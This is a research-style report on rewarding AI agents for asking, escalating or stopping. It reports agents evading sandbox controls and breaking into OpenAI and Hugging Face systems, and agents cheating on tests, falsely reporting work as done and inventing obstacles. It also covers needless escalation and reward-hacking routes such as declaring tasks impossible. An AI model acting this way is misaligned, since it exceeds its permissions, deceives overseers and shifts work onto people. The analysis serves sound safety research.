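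An agent given only the option to quit noticed the ambiguity but sent the money to the first address. When given instructions on when to quit, it stopped and asked the user which address was right. Across the 12 models, the option alone raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the explicit instructions raised it by 0.40. Average helpfulness, on the same scale, fell by less than 0.01 with the option alone and by 0.03 with the instructions.

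The average loss in helpfulness was small, but some models lost more. Under the explicit instructions, GPT-4o quit 58% of the tasks and its helpfulness fell from 1.16 to 0.85. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72%, but its helpfulness fell only from 1.05 to 1.03. If a model can quit most of its tasks and remain almost as helpful, either its attempts at those tasks were worth little or the grader gave credit for stopping. Bonagiri and colleagues favour the first explanation, arguing that the agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly.

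The tasks came from ToolEmu, a benchmark built to expose risky behaviour by agents, so the quit rates don't measure how often the same instructions would make an agent quit a safe and complete request. Such instructions can hurt performance on those requests, as the strict instruction tested on AgentAbstain did for Claude Opus 4.7.

### Needless escalation on solvable tasks

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) directly measured the effect of an escalation tool on solvable tasks. They ran 102 software repair tasks both in a working environment and with various faults. Some faults, such as a source folder the agent had no permission to change, needed outside help, while others cleared by themselves after one or two failed calls.

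Eight models attempted the tasks with and without the tool, under an 80-step limit. Calling the tool ended the run and sent a ticket to a person. Agents without the tool could still stop honestly by submitting their work as unverified, so the comparison isolates the effect of the tool and its instructions better than if those agents had no acceptable way to finish.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
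|---|---|---|
| Outside help needed: reached the step limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Outside help needed: average tool calls after the agent had enough evidence to stop | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Working environment: repair succeeded | 60.8% | 61.3% |
| Fault cleared after two failed calls: repair succeeded | 60.0% | 59.1% |

The tool greatly reduced wasted effort when agents were stuck, with no measurable loss on ordinary repairs. Agents failed almost four in ten of these, so they had some difficult work to avoid. The success rate would have fallen if they had often escalated repairs they could have completed, but not if they had escalated only repairs they would have failed anyway.

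The instructions reserved the tool for lasting problems with the environment that the agent could not fix, so difficulty was not an accepted reason to use it. That restriction may be why agents escalated so selectively. An instruction to ask for help whenever a task seems too hard could have a different effect.

The study did find some needless handovers. On the fault that cleared after two failed calls, agents escalated in 10 of 816 runs. They submitted no repair in those runs, and all ten failed. GPT-5.6 Terra accounted for nine of the escalations, which occurred in about 9% of its runs on this fault.

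All ten agents first met the fault while using the file editor. GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K2.5, the model in the tenth case, continued in 14 other runs that began the same way. All 14 produced a repair, and eight passed the tests. The ten agents that stopped may therefore have had a better than even chance of success if they had continued, though the two groups of runs involved different tasks. They seem to have mistaken a temporary fault for a permanent one, an error of judgement that doesn't require a tendency to avoid hard work.

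Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Terra rate 3,149 tickets from runs that needed outside help, without showing it which model had written each one. It judged that 74% contained enough information for the recipient to act. The tickets almost always explained the obstacle and the help needed, but 36% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already done or checked. GPT-5.6 Terra was also one of the eight models and gave its own tickets the highest score, so the ranking of models is less reliable than the finding that incomplete accounts were common.

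In a further experiment, the researchers tested whether escalation led to finished work. They used Qwen3-Coder-30B, which seldom called the escalation tool, and reminded it of the evidence that it was stuck. When the model escalated, a script repaired the environment and the model resumed the task. The reminders increased repairs from 83 to 217 and solved tasks from 39 to 111 out of 510.

The developer therefore gained 72 solved tasks for 134 more interventions, or about one task for every two interventions. That is very worthwhile if each intervention means changing a file permission, but not if it takes an engineer an afternoon. The model never escalated on 149 tasks in a working environment, with or without the reminders. Since it was reluctant to escalate even when stuck, this result is weak evidence about models that use the tool readily.

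### What a promise of credit can change

None of these experiments gave the agents credit for reporting. If a developer used Gomez's tool in training and added a fixed reward for every report, an agent could collect the reward by reporting every problem, sound or faulty, and still submit a solution. Careful reports from models that have already been trained don't show that models would still report carefully if they were trained with that reward.

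In one small experiment, researchers changed what a model believed about its grading without delivering any reward. They asked Qwen3-Coder-30B to add an automatic type check to a Python package, fix any errors the check found, and commit the result (save it to the project's history). The package already contained errors, and the researchers varied the number.

| Errors in the package | Runs that quit without committing | Of those, runs with no edits |
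|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 of 100 | 1 |
| 51 | 64 of 100 | 50 |
| 258 | 76 of 100 | 71 |

When there were more errors to fix, the model was much more likely to quit without trying to fix any. In one run, it took the blocked commit as proof that the new check worked and reported the job as done. It avoided the work without asking anyone for help, so a count of escalations would not have included this run.

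The experimenters then added a note about grading to the task with 258 errors. When the note offered full credit for a clean commit and none for partial fixes, the model began a genuine repair in 1 of 100 runs. When the note offered credit in proportion to the errors fixed, the model did so in 41 of 100. The model cheated in 12 runs under each version.

None of the 41 runs finished the repair, and the 100-step limit was too low to fix 258 errors. The promise of partial credit therefore increased effort but didn't lead to a complete repair. The experiment also tested only one model, which doesn't reason before it acts, so a model that does might respond differently.

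This partial credit raises the value of trying, whereas a safe credit for stopping raises the value of handing the task over. Under all-or-nothing grading, an agent with almost no chance of finishing has an expected reward close to zero if it tries, but under proportional grading it earns something for every error it fixes.

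## Observations: agents that do not stop, and people who receive the work

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models when the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then gained unauthorised access to systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four contributing patterns: cheating, unauthorised communication, agents adopting one another's goals, and persistence on tasks that seemed impossible.

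### Persistence on unsolved tasks

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a very difficult test of 898 tasks, and they rarely gave up on one. Of those tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet they made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on an improvised message board during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

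The test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, but a record of failure doesn't show which of the 198 are impossible and which may only be very hard. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also found that the longer an agent could work on a task, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and join the message board.

The same persistence makes these models useful. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it spent an hour finding a way to publish a result outside the company, against its instructions.

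Many agents in the July incident also misjudged the grading criteria. They already had the right answer, usually by cheating, but had read online that the test also checked how an agent reached it. They kept working for days to satisfy that check, which OpenAI's version of the grader did not include. Stopping would already have earned them full marks, so a larger reward for stopping could have helped only if earlier training had made them more willing to stop.

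Some agents read the message board, recognised that the others were breaking into outside systems, and refused to take part.

### Graders that reward a safe stop

OpenAI now wants agents to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is corrupted, broken or impossible. It is extending its use of graders that reward agents for these responses and for correctly identifying a broken task. The graders assess how an agent worked as well as whether it finished.

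The incident is a strong argument for some safe credit, because an agent that earns nothing by stopping has an incentive to keep trying, even by forbidden means. A penalty for forbidden methods helps only when the grader detects their use. Credit for an honest stop gives the agent an alternative that scores well even when cheating would go undetected.

The same test also shows how an escape hatch could form. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which some agents in the incident ran on, solved 30% of the ExploitGym tasks. If that rate held across all 898 tasks, the model would fail about 630. OpenAI's models had together solved 700, so roughly 430 tasks would be possible but beyond the model on a typical run. An agent may find many of these hard to distinguish from the impossible ones.

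Suppose the grader gives 1 for a solution, 1 for correctly reporting an impossible task, and 0 for a false report that it catches. If it misses a fraction *f* of false reports, a false report earns *f* on average, while an attempt earns *p*, the agent's chance of success. If the grader misses three false reports in ten, the agent therefore earns more on average by declaring a task impossible whenever its chance of solving it is below 30%.

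OpenAI's graders are meant to reward only correct reports and necessary stops, so the protection they offer depends on how reliably they can identify these. That may be difficult because, according to the technical report, infrastructure faults and subtle configuration errors make it hard to ensure that every training task has a solution. A developer who doesn't know whether a task can be solved can't reliably judge an agent's report that it is impossible.

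OpenAI's announcement doesn't report how often models trained with these graders stop on tasks they could have finished, or how many of their requests for clarification people found necessary.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported results from a new test it had built from difficult or impossible ExploitGym tasks, with a tempting target nearby that the agent had no permission to attack. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

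This test measures whether a model stays within bounds, not whether it gives up too soon. Astra also solved 42% of the ordinary ExploitGym tasks, up from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it probably isn't avoiding hard work in general. But a more capable model could raise its overall score and still abandon some tasks that it would have solved with more effort.

### Symptoms and general techniques

The new graders may treat only a symptom. The agents not only failed to stop but also looked for forbidden routes, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded them for doing so. The tendency also appeared outside this incident. Fortune (2026) reported that METR, an organisation that measures how long AI models can work on their own, could not confidently assess GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities because the model tried to cheat so often.

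If that tendency remains, rewarding safe stops could suppress it only in the situations the graders cover. Developers also cannot prevent the problem by removing every impossible task, because a large training set will always contain some mistakes. On this view, an agent should stay honest even when a faulty task rewards cheating, and training away bad behaviours one at a time won't achieve that.

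OpenAI accepts part of this argument. It acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble this one, and says its priority is to develop general techniques that also work against unforeseen misbehaviour. Its plans include training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and to keep to their original task and permissions when they work for long periods.

Evidence so far is mixed on whether Astra's restraint extends to new situations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that designed its own simulated cybersecurity tests. In these tests, internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, and earlier attempts at the task had failed. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly banned it.

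Astra tried to ask for permission in 81% of cases. In 27%, it went ahead after receiving only automated replies, and its reasoning sometimes identified them as such. A model can evidently learn to ask a question without learning to wait for a person to answer.

Astra might behave better or worse than both sets of results suggest when it believes the consequences are real. In OpenAI's test, it often reasoned about whether the task was intentionally impossible, and in the Institute's tests, it often considered that the environment might be simulated. After publication, OpenAI revised the system card to emphasise that a lack of failures in tests does not establish reliability elsewhere.

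### How often a deployed agent turns to its user

If developers succeed in making agents stop more readily, more work will reach the people who use them. Anthropic's study of Claude Code found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted it more often on complex tasks, but the agent's own stops rose faster.

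Anthropic suggests that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty. This is reasonable, but an agent that avoided hard work would show the same pattern. Product features, such as a mode in which the agent plans before it acts, may also affect the figures.

Besides the choices between approaches, vague requests and missing passwords described earlier, 21% of the agent's stops were to collect diagnostic information or test results, and 11% were to get approval before acting. Only the user can give approval, but a coding agent can often run a test itself. It may still need the user to run the test if the fault appears only on the user's own device. Diagnostic requests and choices between approaches together account for 56% of stops, and in both categories it is hard to tell a necessary question from one that hands the agent's work to the user.

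The study also contains signs that the agent asked too few questions. Users most often interrupted it to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. The agent could probably have prevented some of these by asking first. In another 17%, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

Agents' work doesn't necessarily get worse when people intervene less. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled. The models and the users' experience were both changing, so the figures don't show that fewer interventions caused the improvement.

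### What an answer takes from the user

Anthropic did not measure how long users spend answering questions, or how much longer they take to return to what they were doing. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. That figure does not separate time spent answering questions from time spent giving instructions, reading code and waiting.

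The figures suggest that users' attention is limited. In the first study, half of the agent's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, whether they ended with a finished task, a question or an interruption. A user who starts other work while the agent runs may therefore have to come back almost at once. The longest turns had grown to over 45 minutes, and a user who receives a question after one of those may need time to remember the task.

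Users changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed. It argues that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making the agent safer.

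Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. When an agent hands over a difficult task, the person who receives it may therefore have seen less of the earlier work, and will need a fuller account from the agent.

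Some product designs reduce the time lost to waiting. OpenAI says that in its coding product Codex, GPT-6 Astra can ask a question and continue with work that does not depend on the reply. If nobody answers, it makes sensible assumptions on minor points and waits on important ones. The user still has to read the question and work out an answer.

### Blame after a handover

The person who takes over a task may also take over responsibility for the result. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured this among people. They put students in groups of four and gave each group 20 points to divide. The fair split gave everyone 5 points, while the unfair split gave 9 each to the first and second players and 1 each to the other two, the receivers.

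The first player could choose a split or delegate the choice to the second player, who then had to decide. Afterwards, one receiver could spend a point to take up to seven points from the others. The researchers used these deductions to measure blame. In one variant, the first player could delegate to a die instead of a person.

| Who chose the unfair split | First player lost | Second player lost |
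|---|---|---|
| The first player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The second player, after delegation | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The die, after delegation | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating the choice to another person shifted most of the blame to that person but didn't reduce the total. The two players together lost 5.02 points when the first player chose the unfair split and 5.27 when the second player did. Delegating to a die protected the first player much less, probably because the receivers had nobody else to hold responsible.

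The researchers also tested whether people delegate to avoid blame. The share of first players who delegated rose from 17% when the receivers could not punish anyone to 56% when they could. Delegating was also the most profitable choice. About 40% of second players chose the unfair split, so a first player who delegated earned an average of 0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24), or 5.93 points. First players earned 4.80 by choosing the fair split themselves and 4.73 by choosing the unfair one.

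In a version with ten rounds, the share of first players who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. The receivers did not become stricter with them.

Bartling and Fischbacher propose that people assign responsibility according to how much each action raised the probability of the bad outcome. In the main experiment, 39% of groups ended with the unfair split. Delegation by the first player raised that probability only to 40%, and the second player's choice of the unfair split then raised it to 100%. By this measure, the second player would bear nearly all the responsibility. The measure predicted receivers' deductions better than explanations based on inequality or intentions did, but receivers still directed a quarter of the punishment at the first player, who could have guaranteed a fair result and had not.

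People cannot always shift blame so easily. In *Shifting Blame*, by Garofalo and Rott, the decision maker made the decision and either announced it or left the announcement to a spokesperson. Receivers punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson.

The people in these studies knew that others would judge them and that they could lose money as a result. A reward that penalises only failed attempts can have a similar effect on a language model without requiring any such awareness, because a handover protects the agent's score even when the engineer who takes over also fails. If people blame an agent less after a handover, that does not show that the agent intended to shift the blame.

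A person can also end up with the blame when nobody tries to shift it to them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which the public blamed a human operator who had limited control over an automated system. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In these accidents, the operator absorbs the blame and the technology keeps its reputation.

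One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also left a recurring pipe blockage unresolved for weeks. A presidential commission described these problems but still concluded that the accident would have been minor without the human failures.

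In another case, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. When Elish wrote about the crash, the driver faced possible charges of vehicular manslaughter.

An agent's handover can put an engineer in a similar position. Suppose an agent changes half of a database, cannot continue, and hands the task to the engineer with an incomplete account of its work. If the engineer's next step destroys data, the records will show that the engineer gave the final command. Incomplete accounts were common in the escalation tickets Chen and colleagues examined. However, Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they do not show how often it occurs, and none involves a language model.

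### Students who click through hints

Tutoring software offers a closer parallel for how an easy way out affects effort. Many tutoring programs give increasingly specific hints for each step of a problem, ending with the exact answer to enter. LearnLab's *Help abuse* describes students who click through the earlier hints too fast to read them, then copy the answer from the last one.

The page cites a 2006 study by Aleven and colleagues in which students using one unit of a geometry tutor abused the hints on 36% of their actions. If a rapid series of requests counts as one action, the figure falls to 14%. The choice of measure matters for agents too, because six questions from one stuck agent impose a different burden than one question from each of six agents.

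Researchers use the term "gaming the system" for this and other ways of advancing without learning the material. In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues found that gaming was much more strongly associated with reduced learning than any other off-task behaviour in the classrooms they studied. The association does not prove that gaming caused the loss, because students who were already struggling may have gamed more. But a student who copies the last hint still misses the practice the step was meant to provide, and so does an agent that hands over a task it could have learned to do.

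*Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* cites a study of a year of records from 22 algebra lessons. The study found that features of the software explained more of the variation in gaming than characteristics of the students did. Students gamed more in lessons that were abstract, ambiguous or unclear.

In a randomised trial of a learning program, Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues (2024) found that students who were prone to gaming the system benefited when hints and feedback were delayed rather than immediate.

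The comparison with agents is limited because students, unlike language models, get bored and tired. A student who copies a hint also takes up nobody's time, since the program's authors wrote it in advance, but when an agent asks an engineer for a solution, the engineer has to work one out.

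## Ways to reward asking without rewarding avoidance

Developers can reward useful questions and handovers without rewarding avoidance in at least six ways, which can be compared using the ten coding tasks from earlier. The agent has a 0.9 chance of success on five tasks and a 0.3 chance on three hard ones. The other two are impossible because their tests contradict the specification. For users, a success is worth 1, a failure −0.2 and a handover 0, so the agent should attempt the first eight tasks and hand over the two impossible ones. With a plain safe credit of 0.4, the agent also hands over the three hard tasks.

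| Design | Best-scoring policy on the ten tasks | What the developer must know | How an agent could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller safe credit | Attempt eight, hand over two | The harm from a failure and the worth of a handover | Hand over any task whose chance of success is below the credit |
| Pay for the final result, minus a question cost | Ask about the two contradictions, then attempt all ten | What each answer takes from the person | Ask for the whole solution |
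| Credit only for necessary handovers | Attempt eight, hand over two | Which training tasks are impossible | Learn to spot tasks that the developer has altered |
| Credit for evidence of work or a diagnosis | Attempt eight, hand over two | How to check the evidence | Stage an attempt or invent an obstacle |
| Limit of two handovers | Attempt eight, hand over two | How many tasks need a person | Use up the allowance on hard tasks |
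| Confidence report with a cut-off of 0.17 | Attempt eight, hand over two | The results of training attempts and, at deployment, the costs | Fail more often and report it honestly |

### A smaller safe credit

Any credit between 0 and 0.3 leads to the right policy on these ten tasks, but the right credit depends on the work. If the agent edits customer records and each failure does 5 points of harm, it should attempt a task only when its chance of success is above 5/6, or about 0.83. A developer whose agent does both kinds of work needs two credits, and the agent has to know which one applies.

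A fixed credit can also deprive a learning agent of practice. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead ties the credit to the model's skill. The model can declare a problem beyond its capacity, and the credit for doing so is proportional to a target threshold minus the model's current accuracy on that problem, so it turns negative once accuracy passes the threshold. However, if refusals count as failures in the accuracy figure, the model can raise its credit by refusing more. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by measuring success with a version of their agent that could not refuse.

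### Continuing after the answer

If the agent keeps the task after asking, the developer can grade the finished work and deduct a penalty *c* for the question. Suppose the maintainer can say whether the test or the specification is right, and the answer raises the agent's chance of success on an impossible task from 0 to 0.9. Asking then raises the agent's expected reward by 0.9 − *c*. On a hard task with nothing missing, the answer leaves the chance at 0.3, so asking lowers the expected reward by *c*.

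With *c* at 0.1, the agent earns the highest reward, 7.0, by asking about the two contradictions and attempting all ten tasks. If 0.1 is also the true burden on the maintainer, this policy is worth 6.44 to users, compared with 4.88 for handing the two tasks over.

A useless question lowers the score on any task, so the developer does not have to know which tasks lack information. However, the developer must know how much work went into the answer. If an engineer supplies the whole solution to a hard task, the agent's chance of success rises from 0.3 to 1, and asking raises its expected score by 0.7 − *c*, where *c* is the penalty for asking. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent will ask for the solution every time.

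A flat penalty above 0.7 for asking would stop this, but it would also suppress every genuine question that raises the chance of success by less than the penalty. Deducting points for the person's labour works better. A handover is worth 0 in this example because the person still has the whole task to do, so writing out the solution takes about 1 point of labour. With that deducted, asking for the solution earns about 0 and trying earns 0.3.

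*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) partly accounts for the effort of answering, with a cost function that penalises user messages longer than 50 words and agent messages longer than 100. The agent would lose more points if the engineer replied with a page of code than with a "yes". But a ten-word answer can take an hour to find, and a penalty based on word count would not include that time.

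Training can also go wrong when the penalty for asking is set correctly. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a 4-billion-parameter medical model on simulated patients. The model could request findings one at a time before choosing an action, and it lost 0.03 points for each request. Because the researchers wrote the simulation's rules, they could calculate the best possible policy exactly.

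For patients with chest or abdominal pain, the best policy requests 3.9 findings on average. After training on the final result minus a penalty for requests, the model went from 2.5 requests to 1.8, while its average reward rose from 0.251 to 0.285. In one high-risk case, the best policy requests four findings, orders emergency treatment and earns 0.83. The trained model most often requested one finding and admitted the patient, which earned 0.17. Three more requests would have reduced its reward by 0.09 but allowed a decision worth 0.75 more.

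The reward therefore favoured asking in this case, but the model still learned not to. Asking questions lowers the reward in every episode, while the emergencies that justify them are rare. The test set had only two high-risk cases, so the size of the harm is uncertain. In a second task, on medication refills, the researchers first trained the model on worked examples. Reinforcement learning then cut its requests from 2.8 to 1.3 and raised its average reward from 0.318 to 0.431, but its average reward on seven high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032. A developer who checked only the overall average reward would have seen both models improve.

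### Credit only for necessary handovers

The developer can pay for a handover only if the task is one that the agent really should hand over. Let *q* be the agent's belief that it faces such a task. With a credit of 0.4 for a necessary handover and nothing for a needless one, handing over earns 0.4*q* on average. Trying earns 0.3(1 − *q*) if the agent has a 0.3 chance on a solvable task and none on an impossible one. Handing over therefore pays only when

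0.4*q* > 0.3(1 − *q*), or *q* > 0.3 / 0.7, which is about 0.43.

By the users' values, trying is worth 0.16 on a hard task and −0.2 on an impossible one, so the agent should hand over when *q* exceeds 0.16 / 0.36, or about 0.44. The credit of 0.4 was too generous when given unconditionally, but it is almost exactly right as a conditional credit. An agent that is sure a task is solvable earns nothing by handing it over, however hard the task is. This is a weakness when failure does serious harm, because the agent has a reason to try even with a 1% chance of success.

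Published rewards of this kind imply quite different thresholds. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) uses the simplest reward, giving 1 for refusing an unanswerable maths problem and 0 for refusing an answerable one. Peng and colleagues deduct 0.5 for calling a solvable problem unsolvable. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) deducts 1 for abstaining on an answerable question. On an unanswerable one, it gives 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if the model correctly explains what is missing. The table assumes a 0.3 chance of success on solvable tasks and no reward for a failed attempt.

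| Reward rule | Necessary handover | Needless handover | Belief needed to hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.4 | 0 | 0.43 |
| *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* | 1 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Peng and colleagues | 1 | −0.5 | 0.44 |
| Liang and colleagues, correct explanation | 1 | −1 | 0.57 |
| Liang and colleagues, no correct explanation | 0.3 | −1 | 0.81 |

To apply such a rule, the developer needs labels, which paired tasks can supply. Peng and colleagues block a maze at a junction that every route passes through, then run a search to confirm that no route remains. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) starts with tasks that agents have completed and removes the tools that every successful run used. For AgentAbstain, Liu and colleagues replayed a full solution to the solvable version of each task and rejected the pair if the solution failed. For HiL-Bench, Elfeki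 and colleagues kept a task only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking, and at least one model passed close to 90% of the time when given the answers it would otherwise have to ask for.

Training on pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems can improve a model's ability both to solve problems and to recognise those it can't solve. After this training, Peng and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model detected 88% of unsolvable problems, up from 39%, and solved 69% of solvable ones, up from 43%. When they kept the penalty for false alarms but removed the unsolvable problems from training, the model stopped refusing altogether. The trained model detected at least 89% of the unsolvable problems in every kind of puzzle, but only 40% in competition maths.

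A model can still exploit this reward when it cannot do the task at all. After training, a smaller model of 1.7 billion parameters solved none of the easier mazes and flagged 95% of the impossible ones. It may have been calling nearly every maze impossible, as the untrained version may have done when it flagged 86%. Because 37% of the training mazes were impossible, flagging every maze earns 0.37 − 0.63 × 0.5, or about 0.06 per maze, before any reward for admitting a limit. A model that tries every maze and fails earns 0. Raising the penalty for flagging a solvable maze from 0.5 to 0.6 would have removed this advantage, but the penalty needed depends on the mix of tasks.

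An agent might also learn to spot signs of the developer's editing, such as an obvious gap in the tool list, and miss faults that arise in other ways.

### Evidence of work or a diagnosis

Without labels, the developer can require the agent to justify a handover. Suppose the agent earns the 0.4 credit only if it names the test and the line of the specification that conflict. It can do this for the two impossible tasks. The three hard tasks contain no such conflict, so an honest handover earns nothing, while trying earns 0.3.

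Requiring effort is easier to automate, but the agent can also fake it more easily. Suppose the agent must edit the code and run the tests at least once before it can hand over the task, and the computing time reduces its reward by 0.05 points. A token edit followed by a handover earns 0.35, more than the 0.3 from a quick but serious attempt. A penalty above 0.1 points would remove the advantage, but the agent would have to waste the same effort on every impossible task. Counting steps does not help much either, because an agent that edits a comment forty times looks persistent in the log.

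In a task on anticoagulant doses, Murphy and Saenz gave the model extra credit during training for each finding that reduced uncertainty about the patient. The best policy requested about 3.0 findings per test case. The model requested 1.2 when the extra credit had a weight of 0.03, 2.7 at 0.1, and 4.1 at 0.2, where its average reward was the lowest of the three. The amount of investigation depended largely on the size of the extra credit, so an agent trained this way may gather more evidence than the decision needs.

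A diagnosis is harder to fake if someone can check it. With a credit of 0.4 and a 0.3 chance of success, inventing an obstacle earns more reward on average than attempting the task only if the grader misses more than three quarters of the inventions. With a 0.1 chance of success, it earns more if the grader misses more than a quarter.

Models sometimes invent obstacles even when they aren't rewarded for it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt, agents whose tools had failed either asserted a value they did not have or made up a reason for withholding it. When the tool's response clearly indicated the failure, the agents reported it honestly. Adding one sentence naming a failure state to the prompt cut dishonest replies to about a tenth. Developers can therefore prevent much of the problem by having tools return clear error messages,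 and a grader can check the agent's account against the tool's record.

An agent could also create a real obstacle, for example by deleting a file that the program needs. To catch this, the grader should check whether the reported fault also occurs in a fresh copy of the original task. A real fault may still be irrelevant, so the most convincing test is to repair it and let the agent continue. If the agent then succeeds, the report was useful.

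Rewarding a model for explaining what is missing from a question may improve its explanations only modestly. The model trained by Liang and colleagues abstained and correctly explained what was missing on 55% of unanswerable questions, compared with 0.6% for the untrained model. The figure was still 50% without the reward for explanations, but fell to 8.5% without the worked examples that preceded reinforcement learning, so most of the skill evidently came from the examples.

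### Limits on questions

A developer could keep the plain credit of 0.4 but allow only two handovers in every ten tasks. The agent gains 0.4 by handing over an impossible task and 0.1 by handing over a hard one, so it does best to save both handovers for impossible tasks. If four of the ten tasks are impossible, the agent has to attempt two of them in vain. If none are, it can still gain 0.2 by handing over two hard tasks.

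Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, limited the average number of questions a coding model asked during its tasks. The developer chooses the limit, and after each batch of training runs, the method raises the penalty for asking a question if the model has asked too many and lowers it if the model has asked fewer than the limit.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming tasks with planted gaps, ambiguities and contradictions. Before training, the model asked 0.86 questions per task, and its code passed 69% of the tests on average. With a limit of 0.75 questions per task, it asked between 0.7 and 0.8 and passed about 75% of the tests in two runs. With a limit of 0.5, it asked about half as many questions as before training and did roughly as well. Limits of 0.25 and 0 made it worse than the untrained model. Models with limits too loose to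 have any effect also improved, so the better scores came partly from practice at coding. The limit mainly controlled how often the model asked.

Rajput and Vogelstein counted each question separately to stop the model from packing several requests into one message. This cannot stop the model from asking for the whole solution, which counts as a single question.

If questions below the limit are free, an agent has no reason to leave any unused. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025), agents meant for robots could ask a set number of questions without penalty and lost points only for those beyond it. A larger allowance raised the success rate, but the agents also asked more questions.

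### Confidence reports

With the confidence report that Che and colleagues propose, the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, sets the cut-off below which the agent hands over a task. On the ten tasks, a well-trained agent reports 0 for the two impossible ones, 0.3 for the three hard ones and 0.9 for the rest. If the cut-off is 0.17, it hands over only the impossible tasks. If the deployer sets it at 0.83, for work on customer records, the agent hands over the hard ones as well.

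During training, the developer needs to know the result of every attempt and needs a setting where failures do no damage. The reward must still include the bonus for success, so that the agent cannot gain by failing predictably. Che and colleagues argue that adjusting a finished model's confidence also avoids abstention collapse, provided the model has to answer every question during training.

A model can learn to apply a stated cost much more easily than it can learn its own chances of success. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) calculate the cut-off from the person's labour cost and the cost of an error, and get 0.17 for each of the ten tasks.

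Researchers gave eight models decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan, along with a statement of how accurate a prediction was likely to be. With no costs stated, GPT-5-mini escalated more often than not when the accuracy fell below about 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so when it fell below 91%. For two other models, the fitted escalation rate stayed above one half even at perfect accuracy. A deployer who switched models could therefore greatly change the human workload without intending to.

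DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained one model on worked cost calculations. It made almost no errors with new cost ratios or with a kind of decision it had not seen in training. But the prompts had stated the accuracy to use in the calculation. When the researchers removed that figure, the model made one up, and only about 84% of its decisions were right. An agent facing an unfamiliar bug isn't given an accuracy figure either.

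### Who prices the person's time

Every design eventually needs an estimate of the burden a question or handover puts on a person. Even the design that rewards only labelled handovers needs one to set the size of the credit. The developer sets the training reward, the deployer pays for the agent, and someone else may receive the questions. A deployer that counts only its spending on the agent has a reason to set the estimate too low. The people who receive the questions should therefore have a say in the estimate, and they can supply the best evidence by recording how long the answers take.

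A single penalty for asking may not be enough. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) separates the penalties for interrupting a person, for the time the person spends answering, and for the delay while the task waits. It models several agents that share one person and can also search for missing information themselves. Suppose two agents cannot continue without an answer, and the person is available half the time. If each period of delay loses 4 points on one task and 1 on the other, the person should answer the first task's question first. The second task then waits two extra periods on average and loses 2 points. The loss from asking therefore depends on which other agents are waiting, and Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score based on one task alone is always right.

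They also warn against judging agents by how rarely they ask. In one example, an agent that can withdraw its question if it finds the answer first does better to ask at once and keep searching. The person then has to answer 75% of the time instead of 50%, but the total cost falls from 3.60 to 3.55.
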